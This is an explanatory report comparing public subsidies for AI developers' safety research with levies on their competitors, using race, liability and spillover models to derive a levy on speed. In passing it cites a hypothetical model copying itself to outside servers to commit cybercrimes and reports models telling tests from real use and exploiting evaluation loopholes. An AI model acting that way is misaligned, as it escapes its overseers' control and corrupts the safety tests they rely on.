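# Public funding of safety research at AI firms versus levies on competitors

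## What is being compared, and what counts as better?

Developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Most of their research is capability research, which is meant to make AI systems more powerful or useful. A smaller part is safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), testing, and security.

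A government that wants more safety research and less danger can use subsidies or levies to influence AI developers. A targeted subsidy pays a developer, through a grant or tax relief, only for safety research. A levy is a compulsory charge on a developer's computing power, sales, capability research or speed. If the levy falls on the competitors of a developer that does a lot of safety work, either policy leaves that developer better placed against its rivals. The policies differ in who pays, how the rivals respond, and how everyone outside the industry is affected.

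### A tax credit and a charge on computing power

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from a US advocacy group, sets out a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. A company qualifies only if it spends more than it did the year before and publishes its findings. The memo can be read as applying the credit either to the increase in spending or to the whole amount. If a developer raised its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, the Treasury would give up $10 million on the first reading and $35 million on the second, with $25 million of it rewarding work the developer was already doing.

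The nearest thing to a charge on competitors' computing power is a tax on data centres, where developers train and run their models. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the gross receipts of US data-centre operators at a low single-digit percentage. It would also raise the cost of new data centres by ending several tax breaks for them. In Canada, Alberta plans a 2 percent levy from 31 December 2026 on the computer hardware in data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alberta to Impose 2% Levy on Hardware at Data Centers* (2025). Alberta will offset the levy against provincial corporate income tax, so a profitable data centre that pays that tax bears no extra burden.

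Neither charge singles out the rivals of one developer. Congress could turn the American proposal into a charge on competitors by exempting a favoured developer, but that developer might still bear some of the charge if it rents chips from a competitor. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, another AI developer, in a deal worth up to $120.5 billion, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. SpaceXAI could pass on a charge on its data centres through the rent, even if the law exempted Anthropic.

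### What safety research uses up

The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of qualifying work. Some are plainly safety research: defences against attackers, fail-safe mechanisms, alignment, and methods for interpreting what a model is doing. Others, such as data privacy and research on how people and AI systems work together, are safety research only in a loose sense. A subsidy covering all eight would fund a different mix of work from one covering only alignment and testing.

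In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides the computing power of its chips ("compute") among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The three shares sum to one, so compute used for one purpose is unavailable for the other two. Gan's starting split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

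Those shares are assumptions, but the constraint is real. According to the stock-market filing that Tom's Hardware examined, Anthropic's compute is "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers want more of it than the company can supply. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said safety used 6 percent of its research and development compute in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The newspaper also reports, from Anthropic's draft prospectus, that safety research competes with model development for money and skilled researchers.

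OpenAI is an example of how this competition can undermine a promise. In 2023 it pledged to give a new alignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team within a year, and one of the team's leaders wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Public funding does not immediately give a company more chips. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term compute typically costs it more per unit. A subsidised project may well spend its first year using chips taken from elsewhere in the same company. In Gan's model, taking them from customers doesn't change the date of any capability milestone, while taking them from capability research delays the milestones, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait for better models.

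### Races and equilibrium

A developer chooses its speed and safety spending partly based on what its rivals are doing. Economists call this a race when the first developer to reach some level of capability collects most of the reward, such as market leadership. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model such a race in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so a developer with performance 60 against a rival's 40 wins with probability 60 percent. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, and if a disaster occurs, nobody collects the prize.

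To predict what developers will do in such a race, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. An example with invented numbers shows why an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each goes slow or fast. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, and a fast developer beats a slow one 80 percent of the time. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is zero if both go slow, 10 percent if one goes fast, and 20 percent if both do. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

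| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer goes slow | 50 | 18 |
| Developer goes fast | 72 | 40 |

Going fast has the higher expected payoff in both columns. Both developers therefore go fast and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both went slow.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the same logic into a larger model. Three racing developers pass through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and 4.1 percent under the common rule. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces the assumed racing speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is that when one developer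 holds back alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

Anthropic's public filing seems to describe that problem. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, the company will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the building of better AI.

### Three policies that go by the name of a levy on competitors

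Every developer pays a uniform levy, including any that the government also supports. Suppose each developer in the example pays 25 for going fast. Going fast then yields 47 against a slow rival and 15 against a fast one, less than going slow yields in either case. Both developers slow down, and the chance of disaster drops from 20 percent to zero.

If only the rival pays the same levy of 25, the rival slows down, but the favoured developer still does better by going fast. The chance of disaster falls to 10 percent, half the improvement from charging both. The favoured developer's expected payoff rises from 40 to 72, which gives it a reason to lobby for the rival-only levy. The closest formal treatment is by Jensen and colleagues, who compare a single compute price for all developers with a separate price for each.

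A penalty for missing a safety standard depends on a developer's own conduct, regardless of its competitors, and the developer can avoid it by meeting the standard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but lower profits from AI adoption and may slow adoption. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it fits ordinary product failures better than the dangers in Gan's race. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a similar measure in which the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

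A levy that starts out uniform can end up close to rival-only. The Senate staff's proposal excludes small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies. It treats equipment from before 2024 more leniently, except for the biggest owners, and applies a stricter minimum to operators with more than, for example, $25 billion in data-centre assets. There are sensible reasons for each rule, but every exemption helps some developers against others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the firms an AI tax affects most may shape it to protect incumbents and shift costs to smaller companies.

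### Welfare, transfers and the cost of raising money

Economists here call a policy better if it raises welfare, which is total benefits minus total costs to developers, users, taxpayers and third parties. Payments between these groups cancel out. Third parties are people who neither make nor buy the AI system but may suffer damage from it. The common rule in Gan's race model, however, maximises only what developers stand to gain. It leaves out the value of AI services to users and the losses of everyone else, so even perfect cooperation among developers may not produce the best outcome for society.

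| Group | Targeted subsidy for one developer | Levy on its competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Supported developer | Receives the money; does more safety research | Gains market position if it is exempt |
| Competitors | May learn from published findings; may lose ground | Pay the levy; slow down or scale back |
| Users | Safer products; less service if chips move to safety | Higher prices or later models |
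| Taxpayers | Pay for the subsidy and for the cost of raising it | Receive the revenue |
| Third parties | Less harm if the research works | Less harm if the industry slows; less benefit if the exempt developer speeds up |

Levy revenue is a transfer, so it does not count as a welfare gain. If a developer pays $100 million, the treasury gains what the developer loses. The welfare effect comes from the change in behaviour. If the levy leads the developer to drop a project that would have been worth $30 million to itself and its users but would have caused an expected $50 million of harm to third parties, welfare rises by $20 million, whatever the treasury collects. In the race example, the uniform levy of 25 fully achieves its purpose but collects nothing, because nobody goes fast. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* makes the general point that slowing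 AI and raising revenue conflict, since a tax that sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base.

A subsidy payment is also a transfer, but the government has to raise the money, and taxes discourage some work, saving and investment. The cost of public funds is the loss from raising one more dollar, beyond the dollar itself. If that cost is 30 cents (a figure for illustration), a $100 million subsidy causes an extra loss of $30 million, and the research has to be worth that much more. The same applies to a tax credit, because someone else must make up the missing revenue. A levy that collects $100 million avoids a $30 million loss if the government uses the money to hold down other taxes. But the government may spend the money instead. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee, for example, wants to give priority to direct aid for people whom AI harms economically.

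The levy also causes losses. The economist Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, rates a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual benchmarks. One of these is deadweight loss, the value of projects that the tax prevents and that therefore yield no revenue either. That verdict is fair for a tax meant only to raise revenue. It carries much less weight if computing power harms third parties in ways its price leaves out, because some of the prevented projects would then have cost society more than they were worth. The disagreement therefore depends on how much harm each unit of compute causes.

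### Two failures, two instruments

A rule of thumb in economics, often credited to Jan Tinbergen, is that a government with two separate targets usually needs two separate policy instruments. AI developers may do too little safety research because others share the benefit, and they may move too fast because others share the danger. A subsidy addresses the first problem by making safety research cheaper, and a levy addresses the second by making speed more expensive, but neither obviously addresses both.

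Gan's race model gives some support to the rule. In the model, forcing every developer to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule on research lowers it to 4.1 percent. The compute requirement does less because each developer still gains by speeding up. Subsidies also leave that incentive in place, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel count as a strength. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so a country can have more safety and stay in the race. Whether that is a strength depends on how much of the danger comes from the pace of development.

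The rule is only a rule of thumb, and it fits AI imperfectly. A levy on all computing power also taxes safety research, which runs on the same chips. A subsidy for safety research can speed up capability progress, since some safety work also makes models more useful. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier modelling by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and stifle worthwhile innovation. To exempt safety research from a levy, or to limit a subsidy to it, a government has to distinguish it from capability research, which is harder than counting chips.

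## Why does the firm that pays for safety research not collect its full benefit?

A developer will pay for safety research if it expects the work to earn or save more than it costs. It leaves much of the research's benefit out of that calculation, because the benefit goes to bystanders, to rivals, or to customers who can't tell that they got a safer product. Economists call each of these cases a market failure, and a subsidy or levy that works well against one may do nothing about another.

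### Harm to people who never bought the product

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. If a firm buys a coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that brings down the firm's platform, the victim is a customer. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes, the victims are third parties. A customer can cancel the contract or demand a discount, but a third party can only go to court. The developer therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to prevent the bug than to prevent the cybercrimes.

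The usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm. Courts can do this afterwards through liability, or the government can do it in advance through a corrective levy, also called a Pigouvian tax, equal to the cost that a firm's action imposes on others. A subsidy for safety research is a weaker remedy because it makes a safety method cheaper to invent but still leaves a developer little reason to use the method if it slows the product down and the damage falls on someone else.

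Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that making a developer pay for all the harm its product causes can make it too cautious, because it doesn't collect all of the product's benefit. Suppose that a new system, if it is safe, earns its developer $1 billion and gives users another $2 billion of value beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, it does $30 billion of damage. Releasing it is worthwhile for society as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But a developer that is liable for the full $30 billion will release it only if the chance is below 1 in 31, or about 3 percent, because it weighs all of the harm against a third of the benefit. Liability of $10 billion would make the developer's threshold the same as society's, while liability of only $3 billion would raise it to 25 percent.

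The model's rule is to divide the harm by the total benefit per dollar of profit, which is 3 here. The rule applies to a developer without competitors and assumes that the developer can pay.

### Losses larger than the company

A court can't collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if the damage it might cause exceeds its assets, and such a company has too little reason to be careful. For example, a developer worth $20 billion might have a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion accident, and research costing $300 million might halve that chance. The research would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $100 million, and it won't pay for the research.

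Trout asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most insurance cover any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. These judgments rest on finances from 2025 and have dated quickly. Anthropic's bill for computing power in the first half of 2026 came to nearly $18 billion at an annual rate, so a $20 billion claim is no longer so far out of proportion to the company, though a claim of several hundred billion dollars still would be.

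Precautions cost little to a company that expects a claim to bankrupt it, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This slightly offsets the company's incentive to take too little care, but it matters little when the accident is very unlikely. Studies of environmental damage that Trout cites find strong evidence that companies with few assets take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

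Insurance helps because a company pays the premium every year, before any accident, and can pay less by taking more care. A premium that rises with the risk is therefore close to a corrective levy. For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout suggests the government could charge the premium itself and spend the money on safety. He has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund his research. The practical difficulty is setting a premium for a kind of accident that has never happened.

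### Research that rivals can copy

Some safety work makes only the paying developer's own products safer, such as tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests or building filters around it. Other work helps every developer, such as a basic alignment method, a way of interpreting what models are doing, or a test that any developer can run. The benefit that other firms get from research they did not pay for is called a knowledge spillover.

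A developer can try to keep a general method secret, but its researchers can take what they know to a rival. California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that forbid them from joining one.

Because of spillovers, a developer can profit more from keeping a safety method secret than from publishing it, even when publishing would do the industry more good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method costs $40 million to develop and would save each of three developers $30 million in accidents. If the inventor publishes it, the industry saves $90 million, but the inventor loses $10 million. If the inventor instead keeps it secret and uses its better safety record to win customers worth $15 million in profit from the other two, it earns $5 million on the project, although the industry as a whole has spent $40 million to save $30 million.

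This is the clearest case for a targeted subsidy. The 25 percent tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would give the inventor $10 million for this project, just enough to break even after publishing. The credit's condition that companies publish their findings matters as much as the money, because without it the inventor could take the credit and keep the method secret. A levy on the inventor's rivals would not help, since it gives nobody a reason to publish.

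The problem is worse because research costs the same whether ten million people use the result or a hundred million. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum point out, in work that Trout reviews, that stronger competition leaves each company with lower sales over which to recover that cost. If a project costs $60 million and saves $1 per customer, a company with 100 million customers will pay for it, but four companies with 25 million customers each will not unless they share the cost.

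Firms can reduce this problem without a subsidy or a levy by sharing the cost of research. Car insurers did something similar when they jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. AI developers could pool resources and test models together, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of action under US antitrust law may deter them even when the cooperation is clearly beneficial. There is a reason for antitrust scrutiny, since competitors who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. Members of a joint project also still consider only their own gains, so if most of the benefit goes to third parties, they will fund too little research even when they all contribute.

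### Customers taken from a rival

The $15 million in the example above is business stealing, profit that one firm gains only because another loses it. If customers see two products as almost interchangeable, a slightly better safety record wins many of them from the rival, so each firm may spend more on safety than the improvement is worth to everyone together. If the products are very different, few customers switch, and firms spend too little. Copying reduces business stealing, because an improvement that rivals can match next month wins few customers.

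A developer can also take business from a rival by being faster, and then business stealing works against safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) announced in June, models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. In the model, firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The logic is the same as in the two-developer game described earlier.

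When firms are racing, a levy on speed or computing power fits better than a subsidy because it can reduce the reward for arriving first. The right size for the levy depends on how strong the race is. The paper also finds that mergers, binding advance commitments by firms, and a cautious public competitor can raise welfare in some settings. Unlike a levy, several of these change who is racing or what the racers can promise each other.

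### Safety that buyers cannot see

Suppose making a product safer costs $2 per customer and is worth $5 to each of them. Customers who could see the difference would pay for it, but those who can't will pay the same for a careful developer's product as for a careless one's, so the careful developer earns $2 less on every sale. In the research that Trout surveys, companies tend to fall further below the best level of care when customers can see less of the difference in safety. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases.

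Even an expert buyer has trouble judging how safe an AI product is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer may not know how safe its own product is, and buyers can trust a safety certificate only as far as the test behind it is reliable.

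When buyers can't tell which product is safer, the natural remedies are disclosure, independent testing, and warranties or certificates from someone, such as an insurer, who loses money if they turn out to be wrong. A levy on computing power does not help buyers with this. A subsidy helps if it pays for better tests, since a good test is also research that every developer can use.

### The argument that safety sells

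Anthropic has long argued that the market can reward safety. In its "race to the top" strategy, a developer makes safety a selling point, which pushes its rivals to become safer too. This argument has some merit. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes customers getting upset about unreliable models and a chief executive promising that the company was working on fixes. Once one company finds a fix, the others come under pressure to offer it.

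Research on ordinary products also supports the argument. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whom Trout cites, hold that market pressure can partly or wholly replace liability as a reason to make products safe. Some empirical studies find that stricter liability has little or no effect on product safety.

But this evidence concerns accidents that happen to customers. The essay itself argues against relying on competition, and its example supports that conclusion. Customers complained because the models were failing them in ways they could see. They have much less reason to complain about, or pay to prevent, harm to strangers from a model that is still in testing. So the evidence weakens the case for subsidising work on reliability, which developers have good commercial reasons to do anyway, but has little bearing on research that prevents harm to third parties.

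### One model provider and several competing clients

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines how far the market rewards safety. It considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, lose reputation or pay fines for such mistakes.

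Events follow a fixed order. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using it. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency adds, n is the amount the provider has used, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's own business. The cost of a perfectly trained model is a, the extra cost of imperfect safety is b, and β determines how quickly that extra cost falls as data accumulates. The provider's training acts as shared safety research because it lowers every agency's cost, while an agency's training is private because it lowers only its own.

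The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because part of each one's gain comes at the others' expense. The table applies the paper's formulas to four agencies to show the value, per unit sold, of reducing one agency's unit cost by $1. The product similarity values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are illustrative.

| Who gains | Fairly different products (0.2) | Nearly interchangeable products (0.8) |
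|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | $1.03 | $1.36 |
| The whole industry | $0.77 | $0.45 |
| The industry and its customers | $1.38 | $1.23 |

When the products are nearly interchangeable, 91 cents of the agency's $1.36 gain comes out of its rivals' profits. The agency doesn't care where the money comes from, so it trains more than an industry association would want. That is not necessarily too much for society, because customers also gain from lower costs. When the products are fairly different, the agency's own gain of $1.03 is less than the combined gain of $1.38, so it trains too little.

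The combined figure leaves out any harm that accidents do to customers or third parties. Tsoy shows in an extension that counting harm to customers would not necessarily favour more training, because training lowers costs, which raises sales, and every extra sale carries whatever risk remains.

The provider, by contrast, pays the full cost of training but collects only part of the gain. Suppose that additional training would be worth $10 million to each of the four agencies and would cost the provider $25 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the $40 million total, it collects $20 million and doesn't do the training, so the industry forgoes a net gain of $15 million. Together the agencies would pay more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little, because an agency will also pay for safety that merely helps it take business from the others,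 which raises the provider's investment.

As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up for the provider's shortfall and the final products are just as safe. The industry still loses money, because four agencies do separately what the provider could have done once. The shortfall makes the products less safe when the provider already does so much training that the agencies do none. A subsidy for the provider raises the overall level of safety only in that situation. Otherwise, a government that wants safer products would have to subsidise the agencies' training.

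Tsoy also considers laws that make the provider liable. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. If the law adds liability for harm that nobody paid for before, safety investment rises as long as training can prevent most of that harm. If training can't, the added liability mainly makes AI less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

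The analysis leaves out catastrophes and assumes that clients know exactly how safe the provider's model is. It probably understates the problem for basic alignment research, because the provider at least gets a fee from the agencies that benefit, whereas a developer that publishes an alignment method gets nothing from the rivals that use it.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Releasing a product also produces knowledge about safety, which rivals get for free. Choi and colleagues model two developers that can release a new system now, or test it privately and release it later. After a release, everyone learns whether the system is safe. If the two systems are built similarly, everyone also learns a good deal about the safety of the rival's system.

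This example of the model uses illustrative numbers. The two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 63 percent chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs 100 in liability, and its developer then withdraws it. If both developers are in the market, they split these amounts, except that a developer that entered first alone keeps 60 percent of the market when the other joins. Private testing detects 70 percent of unsafe systems. The table gives one developer's expected profit.

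| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 5.5 | −3.8 |
| Developer waits | 14.8 | 2.4 |

Waiting is better in both columns, so both developers wait and expect a combined total of about 5. If one went first, the expected total would be 11, but the pioneer would expect to lose 3.8 while its rival gained 14.8 from watching. The pioneer's experiment creates a knowledge spillover, just as a published method does.

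The result reverses if, for example, private testing is perfect, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 52 percent, and a developer that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market. Both developers then release immediately and expect 22 each, although they would expect 24 each if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the systems become more alike. When they vary the level of risk, moderate risk tends to produce the race, higher risk produces too much waiting, and with very high risk nobody releases early, whether the developers compete or cooperate.

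"Too much waiting" here means too much for the developers' joint profit. If an unsafe system would do great damage to third parties, society is usually better off when both developers wait, and the free-riding does no harm. Governments should therefore be cautious about paying anyone to release early. The paper suggests preventing the race with the right level of liability, smaller first-mover advantages and less similar systems. It acknowledges that governments have few ways to achieve the last two, and that direct regulation based on risk may be necessary. A levy on early release would discourage the race, but also useful experiments when the possible damage is small.

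### What developers spend on safety

Few public figures exist on spending for safety research. The most informative is that Anthropic used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety research, but this covers only one week at one company. Based on the company's stock-market filing, compute that did not serve customers cost it at least $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that went to research and development, and the sample week was typical, safety research used roughly $390 million of compute in those six months, or a little over 4 percent of the company's total compute bill.

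That is close to the 5 percent in Gan's starting split. The estimate leaves out salaries, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety. The company also presents safety as central to its mission, so its share is a poor guide to what its rivals spend.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and others, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. If Anthropic's share of budget is similar to its 6 percent share of compute, it would have to rise more than fivefold to reach that target. The gap does not by itself measure how much the market underinvests, because the right amount depends on what additional safety research would achieve and who would benefit from it, and a target set as a share of the budget measures neither.

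OpenAI's abandoned promise of a fifth of its compute was further from the target than it sounds, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's stock is less than 1 percent of its total after three years.

Outsiders could not enforce the promise, nor can they enforce most of what developers say they will do about safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements, but most remain voluntary, and a developer under pressure from rivals can drop them.

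## What would a levy on developers correct, and how large would it be?

The right size for a levy on speed depends on how much a developer gains by arriving a month sooner and how much of that gain comes at other people's expense. Gan's race model gives a formula for both.

### How the race works

Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Everyone's compute doubles every six months, so a developer that slows down has more compute when it reaches the later stages. Halving capability research from 50 to 25 percent therefore delays the end of the period only from 18 months to about 22.

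The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI or a similar failure, and it destroys the value of every developer, whichever one caused it. The danger rises as AI models become more capable, and training each stronger model adds further danger. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger. One year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been.

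Delay therefore reduces danger because developers know more when they reach each dangerous stage, but increases it because they spend longer there. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month, V, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when risks are small. A cumulative hazard of 12 percent, for example, means a probability of about 11 percent. When developers race at full speed, a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percentage points through extra knowledge and raises it by 2.6 points through longer exposure, so V is roughly 8.3 points.

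The case for slowing down depends on developers learning about safety during the delay. If they learned nothing, V would be negative at every speed in Gan's baseline, and a levy that slowed them would only prolong the danger.

Developers hurry to win a prize, such as market leadership. Each developer has a business worth B if no catastrophe happens, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. In the baseline, the prize is three times B, so it makes up half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5). Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers may switch to a later model. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. The parameter κ, 7.5 percent per month in the baseline, measures how strongly a head start improves the odds.

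### When a developer accepts another month of delay

Suppose the three developers are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its stake is its own business plus a one-third chance of the prize, or 2B in total.

The delay makes everyone safer, but this developer causes only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay lowers the shared hazard by V/3. That is worth V/3 of its stake. Against this, it has to wait a month longer for its money, which costs 0.25 percent of the stake at Gan's discount rate, r. Its chance of winning also falls by 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times the stake, so that costs another 2.5 percent. The developer accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of developers N, the condition is

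V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. The shared hazard falls by the full V, and nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost is the wait for the money, so the condition is simply

V ≥ r

In the baseline that is 0.25 percent, about a thirty-third of what a racing developer demands. V rises with speed in the baseline, so the industry slows down until V has fallen to the required level. That is why takeoff lasts 69 months under the common rule instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. (The 4.1 percent mentioned earlier applies when the rule also raises safety research to 25 percent of compute.)

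The common rule nearly halts capability research by leaving it only 0.06 percent of compute. Gan also considers a milder rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months. The best rule within that limit gives capability research 7.7 percent of compute. Arrival then takes 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

### The prize and the shared danger

Racing developers go too fast because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates and because each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan removes each cause separately to see how much it contributes.

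| Situation | V needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it creates, but the prize remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the prize first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total improvement. If Gan removes it second, after developers already count all the danger they create, the probability falls from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the total improvement. The two shares average 65 percent.

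Neither order is more correct, because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance of the prize. The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent of the improvement on average, and the shared danger matters more.

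### Deriving the levy

Gan does not calculate a levy, but the two conditions imply one. The derivation here and the levy figures below are this report's own calculations from Gan's model.

Suppose that each developer must pay a share ℓ of its stake for every month by which it beats the common rule's arrival date. A month gained is then worth ℓ less to it. The levy should make the developer stop speeding up at the common rule's pace, where V equals r and the developer's own share of the added danger is r/N. At that pace, its cost and its gain from another month must be equal:

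r/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N − ℓ

Solving for the levy gives

ℓ = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N

With the baseline numbers this is two thirds of 4 percent, or about 2.7 percent of the developer's stake for each month gained.

This levy is corrective because it equals what the other two developers lose from the extra month. They lose 0.17 percent of a stake from the added danger and 2.5 percent from their lower chance of winning the prize, so about 94 percent of the levy offsets business stealing, the shift of that chance from one company to another. Welfare doesn't fall merely because a different company wins, but the levy has to cover this part too because developers hurry to improve their chance of winning.

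For a developer with a stake of $1 trillion (a figure for illustration), the levy would be $27 billion for each month gained. At its rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend less than that on compute in a year. If each month's charge were 2.7% of the remaining stake, a developer that finished in 18 months instead of 69 would lose about three quarters of its stake. Few developers could pay that in cash before the prize arrived, so the government might have to take shares instead.

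The levy must not refund developers that arrive after the common rule's date. A developer far behind its rivals already has little chance of winning the prize and so loses little by waiting, which means a refund of 2.7 percent a month would pay it to keep waiting.

A levy half as large, about 1.3 percent a month, would have roughly the same effect as the rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. Gan's results for weaker prizes suggest that developers would put a little over 7 percent of compute into research and that the probability of catastrophe would be slightly below 50 percent.

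These levies make developers account only for their effects on one another, because Gan's common rule leaves out users and third parties. If a catastrophe would cost third parties $10 trillion, the levy should be about $8 billion higher, because at the common rule's pace, one developer's extra month raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. But if users would gain $8 billion, beyond what they pay, from having that developer's systems a month earlier, the levy should be lower by the same amount. Nobody has good estimates of the cost to third parties or the gain to users.

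### How much the levy depends on the assumptions

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also uses an estimate from the group to derive how fast safety research reduces danger. Nobody has measured how much a head start improves a developer's odds, so Gan sets κ to fit an assumed research share of 50 percent.

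The levy changes considerably when these inputs change.

| Assumption changed | Levy per month gained, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.7% |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, not 75% | 0.5% |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, not 18 | 3.4% |
| Racing developers put 25% of compute into research, not 50% | 2.2% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value, not half | 1.4% |

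The lower danger has the largest effect, partly because it changes the estimate of how much developers want the prize. Developers who race despite a 75 percent chance of losing everything must want the prize very strongly. If the chance is only 25 percent, a much weaker desire explains the same behaviour, and a smaller levy offsets it.

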